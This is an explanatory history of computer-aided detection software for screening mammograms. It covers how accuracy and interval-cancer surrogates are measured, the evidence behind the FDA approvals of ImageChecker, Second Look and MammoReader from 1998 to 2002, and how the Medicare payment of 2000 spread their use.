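# Lessons from AI decision aids adopted before outcome evidence existed

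## What a screening aid is meant to do and how its value is measured

A decision aid is software that gives people information or advice about a case but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, an alarm that warns a nurse of possible sepsis, and a language model that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. Hospitals and other buyers have often adopted such software based on accuracy tests, before anyone had shown that it made patients or users better off.

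American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)*, an evidence review for health professionals, reports that by 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of the screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. The large studies of everyday practice in the review found no increase in the detection of invasive cancer with CAD. To judge how that happened and whether newer aids will do better, readers need some knowledge of what screening involves and what its statistics measure.

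### From mammogram to diagnosis

Screening means looking for disease in people who have no symptoms. For a mammogram, a technologist presses the breast between two plates, which spreads out overlapping tissue, and takes X-rays, normally from two angles. A radiologist then looks for masses, clusters of tiny calcium deposits and other irregularities. Most women get a negative or benign result and need no further tests until the next round. If something looks doubtful, the clinic recalls the woman for more images, and if those do not resolve the doubt, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) for a pathologist to examine under a microscope.

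In the United States, about one in ten women screened is recalled, while about one in two hundred has cancer. *Tomosynthesis vs Digital Mammography Screening in Women with a Family History* reports results from 380,561 digital mammograms of women with a family history of breast cancer. Out of every 10,000 examinations, about 1,010 led to a recall, 141 to a biopsy and 54 to a cancer diagnosis.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and settle disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes an editorial in which Elmore and Lee put the American false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries. The National Cancer Institute notes that American clinics recall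 twice as many women as British ones but find cancer at the same rate. An aid supplements a single radiologist in an American clinic, but in a European programme it has to be judged against the second radiologist.

### The accuracy of a reading

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as negative. Positive predictive value is the share of women with positive readings who turn out to have cancer. Of the three, it is the most relevant to a recalled woman, who wants to know how likely she is to have cancer.

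Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have cancer. A radiologist with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, both close to American averages, finds 40 cancers, misses 10, and recalls 995 of the 9,950 healthy women. Now suppose an aid raises sensitivity to 84% but lowers specificity to 87%.

| Per 10,000 women screened | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 40 | 42 |
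| Cancers missed | 10 | 8 |
| Healthy women recalled | 995 | about 1,294 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 3.1% |

The two percentages changed by similar amounts, one rising four points and the other falling three, but they apply to groups of very different sizes. The clinic finds 2 more cancers and raises about 300 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each additional cancer. Most of the women who get a false alarm will need only more images. Some will have a biopsy, and the patient version of the National Cancer Institute's review describes anxiety that lasts from a few days to years.

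Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If half the women in the example had cancer, the same unaided radiologist would have a positive predictive value of 89%. Researchers often test aids on collections of mammograms enriched with cancers. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* lists this practice among the weaknesses of the evidence on newer systems. Such collections include few healthy women, so false alarms seem a smaller problem than they would be in actual screening.

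Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A radiologist who recalls women at the faintest doubt catches more cancers but also frightens more healthy women with false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold for recall. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

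AUC helps to show whether a reader is better at identifying which women have cancer or simply recalls more women. A common textbook model treats the reader's suspicion as a score that follows two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. Under that model, the unaided and aided figures in the example lie on practically the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.93. The aid may therefore not have made the radiologist any better at telling the two groups apart. The radiologist could have found the same number of additional cancers, with the same number of additional false alarms, by recalling women a little more readily without the aid.

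### Missed cancers and harmless ones

Nobody knows on the day of the reading which women have cancer, so researchers have to wait and count the cancers that appear after a negative result. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, but the radiologist overlooked or misjudged them. Others grew fast and could not be seen at the time, and *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* calls these true interval cancers. A screening aid's marks on the earlier image could have helped only with cancers that had left some trace there.

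Screening can also find cancers that did not need to be found. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells line a milk duct but have not spread beyond it. Doctors cannot reliably tell which cases will turn into invasive cancer and which would never cause harm, so they treat nearly all of them. American doctors diagnosed 4,900 cases in 1983, before mass screening, and the National Cancer Institute expected about 59,000 in 2025.

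Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient. How often it happens is uncertain. The Institute estimates that it accounts for 20% to 50% of the cancers that screening finds, but describes both methods behind that range as imperfect. In a Canadian trial of women in their fifties, adding mammography to a physical examination quadrupled the number of DCIS cases found and made no difference to deaths from breast cancer.

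Accuracy statistics commonly count DCIS as cancer. If the two additional cancers in the worked example were both DCIS that would never have caused harm, sensitivity would still rise from 80% to 84%, and two women would have unnecessary surgery.

### Levels of evidence

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, set out six levels for judging the value of an imaging technology, and argued that success at each level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at higher levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, use a version adapted to software. In the original, level 2 covers the accuracy of the image's interpretation, normally by a human reader. The adapted version puts the software's own accuracy at level 2 and the performance of the radiologist who uses it at level 3. This separation is essential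 for a decision aid because the software's accuracy affects the patient only through the radiologist's reading.

| Level | What a study has to show | How an aid can succeed here and fail at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | The software works and gives consistent output | It marks the same spots every time, and they are the wrong spots |
| 2. Accuracy of the software alone | It separates cancer from non-cancer | It marks a cancer, and the radiologist dismisses the mark as one more false one |
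| 3. Performance of the reader with the aid | Radiologists judge better with it than without it | The better judgement leaves the patient's treatment as it was |
| 4. Change in treatment | Doctors treat or follow up patients differently | Surgeons remove lesions that would never have caused harm |
| 5. Change in health | Patients live longer or better | The gain is real but too small for its cost |
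| 6. Value to society | The benefit justifies the expense | |

The last failure has a close parallel in screening with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. In a modelling study summarised by the National Cancer Institute, tomosynthesis reduced false alarms and was likely to prevent a few deaths, but each year of healthy life gained cost between $195,000 and $270,000, above the usual American ceiling of $50,000 to $150,000.

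Most research stays on the lower levels of this ladder. Antonissen and colleagues searched for published evidence on 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe in March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of the products and nothing above level 2 for another 35%. The number of papers grew quickly between 2020 and 2023, but the share that addressed level 3 or higher stayed at about a quarter. One reason is that imaging researchers tend to treat accuracy as a stand-in for benefit. They assume that treatment will follow and will work, an assumption that *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* calls often invalid. Regulation also contributes. *Beyond Accuracy* observes that manufacturers' submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration for laboratory tests consist largely of evidence from levels 1 and 2, which may not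 satisfy the insurers who decide on payment.

A result can also fail to hold at the same level when conditions change. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* separates efficacy, the benefit under ideal conditions of use, from effectiveness, the benefit in ordinary practice. A reader study, in which volunteer radiologists read a prepared set of cases with and without an aid, comes closer to measuring efficacy. The volunteers know they are being tested and that the set contains many cancers, whereas a radiologist in a clinic may read for hours without seeing one.

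### Where the aid enters the reading

An aid's performance also depends on when the radiologist sees its marks. In a second-look reading, the radiologist first judges the mammogram unaided, then turns on the aid and checks the places it marks. If the rules let a mark add a recall but never cancel one, sensitivity can only rise and specificity can only fall, though how much each changes is an open question.

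In concurrent reading, the software's output is on the screen from the start. This saves the second pass, and a reader may drop a weak suspicion where the software has marked nothing. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own judgement, including when it marks nothing. A reader may then give an unmarked cancer less attention than they would have without the software.

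In triage, the software assesses the image before anyone reads it. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the software sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and also gave the radiologists detection support. Guidelines from ten Italian scientific societies call for the same kind of sorting, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. Much of the expected gain is in radiologists' time, so a trial may need to show only that patients do no worse.

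Software can also replace one of the two readers in a double-reading programme. Its own accuracy then matters much more, because nobody reviews its opinion before it is compared with the other reader's. That accuracy varies considerably between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for software alone, but a new setting could expect a value anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The review supports AI as a second reader, provided that each programme first tests it on the women it screens, but finds no adequate evidence for replacing radiologists altogether.

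A newer use of AI begins after the mammogram has been read. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes research on women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

Evidence from one of these arrangements does not carry over to another. A trial comparing triage with reading by two European radiologists provides little evidence of what the same software would do in an American clinic, which has a single reader and a higher recall rate.

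### Why trials count interval cancers instead of deaths

Breast cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, but it is nearly impossible to judge an aid by comparing deaths with and without it, because the expected difference is so small. In models that the National Cancer Institute cites, screening 1,000 American women every two years from age 50 to 74 takes about 11,200 mammograms and averts 6.7 deaths. If we assume, crudely, that deaths averted rise in proportion to sensitivity, an aid that raises sensitivity from 80% to 84% would avert 5% more deaths, or about one more for every 3,000 women screened over those 25 years.

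In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated trials with a far larger contrast, breast screening against no screening, and 18,000 to 80,000 women in each group. They built the simulation so that screening saved lives, but only 24% of the trials detected the fall in deaths, while 74% detected a fall in advanced cancers.

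Time is the other obstacle to a mortality trial of a screening aid. The National Cancer Institute considers a new mortality trial of screening itself unachievable, because denying women screening would be unethical and the trial would need at least three decades of follow-up. The ethical objection doesn't apply to a trial of an aid, since both groups would still get their mammograms, but the wait would still be a problem because the software would be obsolete long before the result came in.

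Trials therefore rely on surrogate measures, which are easier to obtain than the outcome that matters and stand in for it. The number of cancers found is the quickest to collect, but overdiagnosis inflates it. Counting interval cancers, which surface between screens, partly guards against that error. Their rate should fall if the additional cancers an aid finds would soon have caused symptoms, and stay the same if those cancers are harmless.

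Interval cancers are also dangerous. Earlier studies cited in *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women’s Health Initiative Trials* found that women with an interval cancer are two to three times as likely to die of breast cancer as women whose cancer was found by screening. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports that a low interval-cancer rate predicted a later fall in deaths in the old randomised trials of screening. It also compares two early Danish programmes. Copenhagen had fewer interval cancers than Funen in the first three rounds, and deaths fell further among its screened women. But a larger share of women attended on Funen, and deaths fell by similar amounts among all the women the two programmes targeted.

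The National Cancer Institute nonetheless holds that no one has validated the interval-cancer rate as a substitute for mortality. An aid could lower the rate without helping anyone live longer if the cancers it caught earlier were ones that would never kill, or ones that would kill no matter when doctors found them. Data from past trials do not settle whether such a substitute is valid, as Sasieni and colleagues show for a related measure, the number of advanced cancers. In their breast-screening simulations, a valid substitute had an average correlation of 0.58 with mortality across trials, but a worthless one still reached 0.32.

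Sasieni and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the share of women who attend screening predicts the fall in deaths very well across a set of similar trials. A new trial then has excellent attendance, but the health service is so overloaded that women wait months for follow-up appointments, and screening saves no one. Sasieni and colleagues conclude that a surrogate needs a causal argument, and separate studies to test each step of it.

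Interval-cancer rates are hard to compare between programmes because more cancers surface between screens when the screens are further apart. Interval cancers make up 12% to 26% of cancers under annual screening and 32% to 38% when women attend every three years. A trial needs a very large sample and a control group screened on the same schedule. Gommers and colleagues followed 105,915 women in MASAI and recorded 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, fewer than 200 cases in all. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary double reading, which allowed for a rate up to 20% higher. The trial did not establish whether AI reduced interval cancers, because the statistical uncertainty ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

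## The first detection systems and the evidence that got them approved, 1993 to 2002

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three CAD systems for mammograms between 1998 and early 2002: ImageChecker, MammoReader and Second Look. Their manufacturers estimated that each could have led to earlier diagnosis of between a fifth and a quarter of the cancers studied. They went back to old mammograms, counted the overlooked cancers that the software marked, and estimated how many of those a radiologist would have acted on. None of the approval studies counted how many more cancers radiologists found when they used the software on women who came for screening.

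### Why radiologists wanted a second pair of eyes

Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago argued for CAD at a January 1996 workshop summarised in FDA (1996). Schmidt estimated that radiologists missed 30% of the breast cancers present on mammograms. A second radiologist could find up to 15% more cancers, but only about 5% of American practices used one. The Chicago group's software could detect about 85% of cancers, with one or two false marks per image. It could also detect about half of the lesions that radiologists had overlooked. The university's clinic had already run it on more than 5,000 mammograms. Schmidt thought that CAD was ready for other clinics and that its introduction was inevitable.

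Other speakers, several of whom worked on software for cervical smears, were more cautious. David Zahniser of the manufacturer Cytyc wanted the proportion of positive cases in trials to be no higher than in routine practice, because participants become unusually vigilant when many cases are positive. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories feared that marketing would push laboratories into adopting new devices too early, and that standards of care would change by default "in the face of a dearth of clinical outcome studies". He suggested that FDA require further studies after approval. Participants in the afternoon discussion were lenient about false marks, which they expected training and experience to deal with. They also argued that a device that only aids a diagnosis need not meet the same standard as one that makes the diagnosis.

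R2 Technology, a Californian company, was founded in 1993 to market the Chicago research. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), R2 began selling ImageChecker in Europe in 1997 and had placed about six systems there by the summer of 1998. In the United States, it chose premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, hoping that its rivals would have to do the same and that the poorer ones would drop out.

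### From film to marks

Mammograms were still on film, so a CAD system had to include a scanner. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for CADx Medical Systems' Second Look describes the whole process.

1. An operator feeds the films into the scanner, where a laser turns each one into a digital image.
2. To find calcium deposits, the software intensifies small bright spots, separates them from the background by comparing them with the brightness around them, and keeps those with a shape typical of cancer. It then groups the spots. Each spot must lie within 3 millimetres of another in its group, and a group must have more than three. The software measures how the spots are spread out and how bright they are, and keeps the groups that meet its criteria.
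3. To find masses, the software uses a coarser copy of the image, with a resolution of 0.7 millimetres. A filter emphasises bright, roughly round areas, and the software compares their size and shape with reference values.
4. The software gives each candidate a score that reflects how likely it is to be cancer. It compares the scores across all the images from one woman's examination and keeps the set most likely to contain a cancer.
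5. A printer produces small copies of the films, with a rectangle around each suspicious group of calcifications and an ellipse around each suspicious mass.

ImageChecker displayed its marks on video monitors instead of paper. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to distinguish lesions from normal tissue.

Plenty of harmless tissue is also bright and round, and the software marked a lot of it. Intelligent Systems Software, a Florida company, made MammoReader. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record now lists it under the name Second Look, as does Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (P010038)*, which transcribes its approval summary. On 300 consecutive screening examinations, MammoReader made 1,099 marks, or 3.7 per woman, and FDA assumed that virtually all were false. At a rate of one cancer per 200 women, a radiologist would have to look at more than 700 false marks for each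 woman who had cancer.

### Unaided reading first, marks second

The FDA approved all three systems only for use after an unaided reading. Radiologists using Second Look had to decide whether a woman needed further tests before they looked at the printout. If the printout had no marks, the reading was over. They had to base the decision on the films, not the printout. Under MammoReader's instructions, too, any recall the radiologist had already decided on still stood.

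FDA reasoned that Second Look could not increase the number of missed cancers as long as radiologists used it as labelled, reading the mammogram before looking at the printout. But the operator put the printout into the woman's folder before the radiologist opened it, so only self-discipline kept the radiologist from looking at the marks first. A radiologist who did so would be open to automation bias. Radiologists in the recall studies of Second Look and MammoReader followed the labelled order, so those studies don't show what happens when a hurried reader does not.

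### ImageChecker and the 115 missed cancers

The main published evidence for ImageChecker comes from Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*. They collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer had later shown up on a screening mammogram. The original radiologists had not acted on these earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of the 427 warranted recall. ImageChecker marked the cancer on 89 of those 115, or 77%, and the researchers concluded that the software could reduce missed cancers by 77%.

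The 77% measures the software alone. It equals the benefit to women only if a radiologist would have recalled every one of the 89 after seeing the mark. The original radiologists had looked at the same films and not recalled the women. Some had presumably overlooked the cancer, and a mark might have helped them. Others may have seen the spot and thought it harmless, in which case a mark would have added no new information.

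FDA (1998) gave the public a lower figure in a paper from its press office, which stated that ImageChecker had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88. Warren Burhenne and colleagues' counts would put the rise at 79% (427 of 542) to 95% (516 of 542) if radiologists acted on every correct mark. The press paper gives no calculation, but it estimates that radiologists had overlooked only half of the missed cancers and had taken the rest for benign. That would make 10 overlooked cancers in every 100, and if the software marked 77% of them, the total detected would come to 87.7. If FDA calculated its figure this way, the whole difference between 88 and 95 comes from an assumption about how radiologists respond to marks, which nobody had measured.

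Warren Burhenne and colleagues also compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed ImageChecker. The rate fell from 8.3% to 7.6%, so they found no sign of more false alarms. But ImageChecker could only add recalls, not cancel them, so it cannot have caused the fall. Something else, perhaps chance or a different mix of women, must have lowered the rate, and it could have hidden an increase due to the software.

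The case for approval nonetheless looked strong in 1998. Radiologists were missing many cancers that were visible in hindsight, and few American clinics could afford a second reader. ImageChecker left the decision with the radiologist and did not seem to raise the recall rate. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. FDA's panel of outside advisers endorsed the system unanimously, according to *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the panel that ImageChecker could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists were then identifying. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency received the application in December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998. FDA approved the protocol for a post-approval study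 in February 1999.

Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that ImageChecker was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist", and asked whether clinics would want to pay $179,500 for it plus running costs. Sickles was something of an insider, as a co-author of the ImageChecker study published two years later. A direct comparison with a second radiologist would have answered his question about the price, but the study did not include one.

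### Second Look and its 80 cancers

CADx Medical Systems supported Second Look with two studies, ROSE-1 and ROSE-2. The main part of ROSE-1 used the same approach as the ImageChecker study and explicitly allowed for marks that a radiologist would dismiss. Its result became a claim of "at least 26.2%" fewer missed cancers.

The researchers collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign up to two years before a screening mammogram led to a cancer diagnosis. Three radiologists who did not know the outcome reviewed them, and at least one recommended further tests in 313 cases. Two other radiologists, who could see the later mammogram, confirmed that in 177 of these cases the panel had picked out a spot where the cancer later appeared. Second Look marked 62.7% of the 177, or about 111.

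The researchers then weighted each case by the share of the panel that had found the cancer unaided. A marked cancer that two of the three had found counted as two-thirds of a detection, and the weighted total was 80.3. They put the number of missed cancers at 306 by adding the 242 cases in which the cancer was visible in hindsight and all 64 cases in which no panel member had recommended further tests, as if the cancer had been visible in those too. Dividing 80.3 by 306 gives 26.2%.

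The published version, *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Brem, Baum and colleagues, 2003), reports different percentages calculated from the same cancers.

| What the 80 cancers are divided by | Result | Meaning given to it |
|---|---|---|
| 123 missed cancers that warranted further tests, weighted by the panel's votes | 65.0% | Share of these cancers that radiologists would have found with CAD |
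| 306 earlier mammograms on which the cancer was visible or assumed to be | 26.2% | Reduction in missed cancers |
| 377 cancers found at the later screen | 21.2% | Relative increase in radiologists' sensitivity, from 75.4% to 91.4% |

Brem and colleagues concluded that for every 100,000 women whose cancer was identified without CAD, radiologists using it would find an additional 21,200 cancers. The word "additional" is misleading, because screening found all 377 cancers in the study anyway, one round later. A clinic that used CAD to find 80 of them early would not find those 80 at the next round. Its total would rise when it first installed the software and then fall back towards the old level, though some women would be diagnosed earlier.

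FDA accepted 26.2% as a minimum. It argued that a panel member who did not recommend further tests might not have noticed the cancer, and would have acted if a mark had pointed to it. The weighting assumed that every such member had seen the cancer and dismissed it, which would make the estimate too low. But the panel was also much more willing to recommend tests than a radiologist in a clinic. At least one member did so in 83% of the cases, and in 136 of those 313 cases none of the spots they chose matched the later cancer. The usual American recall rate is about 10%. The panel's decisions are therefore a poor guide to how a radiologist in a busy clinic would respond to a mark, and the true figure could well be below 26.2%.

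ROSE-1 and the ImageChecker study included only cancers found on a later screening mammogram, so they also could not show whether the systems helped detect interval cancers, the more dangerous group. FDA's summary for Second Look classifies the missed cancers as masses (66%) or calcifications (34%) but does not separate invasive cancer from DCIS, so some of the earlier diagnoses may have been of harmless disease.

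Two smaller parts of ROSE-1 tested the software without a reader. Second Look marked 791 of 930 cancers that radiologists had already found on screening mammograms, or 85%. The researchers also ran 25 cancer cases ten times through each of three machines, and the software marked the cancer in 745 of the 750 runs.

ROSE-2 came closest to observing the aid in use. Ten experienced radiologists at five institutions read 3,946 consecutive screening mammograms, first unaided and then with the printout. They recommended further tests for 657 women (16.6%) before seeing the marks and for another 20 afterwards, which raised the rate to 17.2%. These figures include early follow-up appointments as well as immediate recalls. In 92% of cases, the marks added no more than 20% to the estimated reading time.

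FDA called the increase statistically and clinically insignificant because the ranges of uncertainty around the two rates overlapped. That test suits comparisons between two separate groups of women, but in ROSE-2 the same radiologists read the same mammograms twice, and all 20 added recommendations came after they had seen the printout. The increase was small, about 5 per 1,000 women, but unlikely to be due to chance.

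FDA also noted that the same radiologists had recommended further tests for only 13.3% of women in the months before the study. During the study, their rate was more than three percentage points higher even before they saw the software's marks. FDA took this as evidence that ordinary variation was much larger than any effect of the software. It could equally mean that radiologists in a study recall more women on the first reading because they know software is about to check their work, which leaves fewer recalls for the software to add. In that case, ROSE-2 would have underestimated how much the software would raise the recall rate in ordinary practice.

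The results of ROSE-1 and ROSE-2 are hard to reconcile. At one cancer in 200 women, about 20 of the 3,946 women in ROSE-2 would have had cancer. With the unaided sensitivity that Brem and colleagues calculated, radiologists would have found 15 of those cancers among their 657 original recommendations, or about one in 44. A 21% improvement would mean three more cancers among the 20 recommendations added after radiologists saw the software's marks, or about one in seven. The added recommendations would then have been about six times as likely to reveal a cancer as the original ones. That is possible, but a more natural explanation is that radiologists dismissed nearly all the marks, including many of the correct ones. Following up the 20 women with added recommendations would have tested this directly, though only roughly with so few women. FDA's summary does not report how many of them had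 cancer.

A larger study of the same kind was feasible. The label required radiologists to read each case unaided first, so researchers could have recorded their decisions before and after seeing the marks and counted the cancers among the added recalls, without needing a control group. By the same arithmetic, a study of 40,000 women would have found about 30 additional cancers if the claim was right.

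### MammoReader's recalls

The MammoReader study had 327 cancer cases from six clinical sites, each with an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had read as negative. Unlike the samples for the other two systems, this one included 96 cases in which the later mammogram was diagnostic, meaning the woman had symptoms or a specific finding to investigate. Three radiologists judged whether the cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram and whether they would have recalled the woman if something had drawn their attention to it. They had both sets of films and the reports, so they knew where the cancer was.

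The manufacturer weighted the cases by the radiologists' votes, as in ROSE-1.

| Radiologists who would have recalled the woman | Cases | Marked by MammoReader | Weight | Marked cases after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 39.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 41 | 2/3 | 27.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 26 | 1/3 | 8.7 |
| Total | 165 | 106 | | 75.0 |

According to the summary, 23% (75/327) of women with breast cancer and an earlier screening mammogram could have had their cancer discovered earlier, by an average of 14 months. The percentage "may be overestimated", according to the same document, because the radiologists knew the outcome when they judged the earlier films. The study was also not designed to measure how many additional cancers the software would detect in a screening population. The panels for the other two systems, ImageChecker and Second Look, did not know the outcome, but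 their studies did not measure detection in a screening population either.

The table also shows that MammoReader was worse at finding cancers that looked less obvious to experts. It marked 74% of the cancers that all three radiologists considered suspicious, but only 46% of those that just one did.

MammoReader's manufacturer ran a better-controlled experiment on false alarms than either of its rivals. Ten radiologists each read 300 consecutive screening examinations, a random half of them with MammoReader's help. They learned whether a case was aided only after finishing the ordinary reading. The recall rate was 15.1% without the aid and 18.1% with it, a relative increase of 20%, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 33%. Recall rates rose by about ten percentage points for each of the two radiologists who read the fewest mammograms a year. Three others recalled fewer women with the aid, probably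 by chance, since each radiologist read only 150 cases with it and 150 without.

In a clinic with those rates, the aid would cause 300 more recalls for every 10,000 women. If 50 of the women had cancer and the 23% estimate was right, about 11 or 12 would get an earlier diagnosis, which is roughly 26 extra recalls for each. That is not much worse than ordinary American screening, which recalls about 20 women for each cancer found. If radiologists acted on only a quarter as many correct marks as the estimate assumed, there would be over 100 extra recalls for each earlier diagnosis. FDA judged the increase in recalls acceptable in view of the improvement in earlier detection, although the manufacturer had measured the increase and only estimated the improvement.

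FDA approved MammoReader on 15 January 2002 and Second Look on 31 January, according to FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for January 2002* (2002). It sent neither application to the advisory panel that had reviewed ImageChecker. FDA said that both applications largely duplicated information a panel had already seen, which the law accepts as a reason to skip panel review. The study designs were familiar, but a 20% increase in recalls was a new result that outside experts might have wanted to comment on. The published ImageChecker study had found no increase.

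### The rewritten ImageChecker claim

R2 had meanwhile improved its software. *New version of R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* (Diagnostic Imaging, 10 May 2000) reported that version 2.2 marked 98% of calcifications and 86% of masses, with 20% fewer marks overall. About 100 systems were then in service. R2 had tested the new version on data from the trials behind the original approval. Testing on old cases costs little, but it can overstate the accuracy of software whose developers have already learned from those cases. Participants in the 1996 workshop had warned against mixing the cases used to build a system with those used to test it.

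R2's executives believed that for every 100,000 cancers detected by mammography, version 2.2 of ImageChecker could lead to the early detection of another 14,200. Six days after this was reported, FDA approved a change to ImageChecker's labelling "with respect to efficacy" (*PMA Final Decisions Rendered for May 2000*, 2000). The new claim used a figure of 30,500, more than twice as high. Both figures were for the same version, so the difference probably came from the assumptions about what radiologists would do.

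In February 2002 FDA approved a replacement claim. FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for February 2002* (2002) lists both the old claim and the new one, which was that ImageChecker could result in earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers that screening currently detects, in women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before. The range of uncertainty was 19.4% to 27.4%. A count of 100 cancers out of 427 would give exactly these figures, and Warren Burhenne and colleagues' study had 427 earlier mammograms, so the claim very likely rests on the same films.

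The revision lowered the figure and changed the claim from finding additional cancers to diagnosing earlier the cancers that screening would find anyway. It also made the figure an upper limit and excluded women attending their first screen, because a study of earlier mammograms could show nothing about them.

FDA received the request for the change on 5 February and approved it on 11 February, according to the copy of the record in beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*. The average for such supplements that month was 126 days. FDA's list includes no reason for the revision. Less than four weeks earlier, the agency had approved MammoReader, whose labelling it had worked with the manufacturer to refine, and it may have wanted the competing products to make comparable claims. By the time it approved the revision, FDA had allowed the figure of 30,500 for almost 21 months.

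## How Medicare payment spread the technology, 2000 to 2017

FDA approval allowed R2 to sell ImageChecker but gave clinics no income to pay for the machine. In 2000, two years after approval, only a handful of American centres offered CAD on site, according to Oncology News International's *Company Offers Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. One Californian company sold the analysis directly to women for $75. Diagnostic Imaging's *iMammogram.com offers follow-up CAD screening for $75* describes the company's supermarket discount coupons and endorsement by the comedian Whoopi Goldberg. In December 2000 Congress ordered Medicare to pay extra for CAD, without asking for evidence that it helped women.

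### What Congress agreed to pay for

Section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000 set two new Medicare rates for mammograms from April to December 2001, according to *Medicare Provisions in the Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection*, a summary from Congress's research service (Chaikind, Tilson and colleagues, 2001). Medicare would pay 150% of its diagnostic mammogram rate when a machine took digital images directly, and would add $15 to the ordinary payment when technology converted film to digital form. Software then had to analyse the image "to identify possible problem areas", a condition quoted in AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Only ImageChecker had FDA approval to do that for breast images.

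Many clinics probably got less than $15 for using CAD. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) required Medicare's contractors to pay the lowest of three amounts: the clinic's charge, the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram, or $84.23 (the standard $69.23 plus $15). AuntMinnie put the average diagnostic rate at about $81, so CAD brought in about $12 in an average area.

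Congress let the Medicare agency decide whether examinations after 2001 needed a new billing code. The agency created one for January 2002. Under the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare Carriers Manual* (2001), clinics could bill it only with a screening mammogram. The components listed in AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) add up to a fee of $17.74 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003. The radiologist's share of the $19.13 was $3.31, and the rest covered equipment and other practice costs.

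Chaikind and colleagues list no requirement in section 104 for evidence on CAD, either before coverage began or afterwards. Congress did ask for evidence on other services in the same Act. It requested an analysis by the National Academy of Sciences before deciding whether Medicare should cover thyroid screening. It agreed to cover nutrition therapy for people with diabetes or kidney disease, but required a report on how well the therapy worked.

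### Who lobbied for the payment

The documented lobbying in 2000 concerned digital mammography. Morgan Nields, chief executive of the manufacturer Fischer Imaging, told Diagnostic Imaging that Fischer and GE Medical Systems backed two bills introduced that September. GE declined to confirm this. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a patients' group, also supported the bills, hoping that digital images would reveal lumps that film missed. Nields preferred to go through Congress because the Medicare agency might take longer and decide less favourably.

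The House bill, the *Medicare Access to Digital Mammography Act of 2000*, would have set a payment of $155 for a digital screening mammogram and contained nothing for CAD. The CAD payment entered the legislation sometime in the next three months. It is unclear who proposed it, but GE had an interest in both technologies. It had been the main investor in R2's $11 million funding round of May 1998 and agreed to package ImageChecker with its digital machines, according to Diagnostic Imaging. An industry summary, *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, puts section 104 first among the provisions important to device makers.

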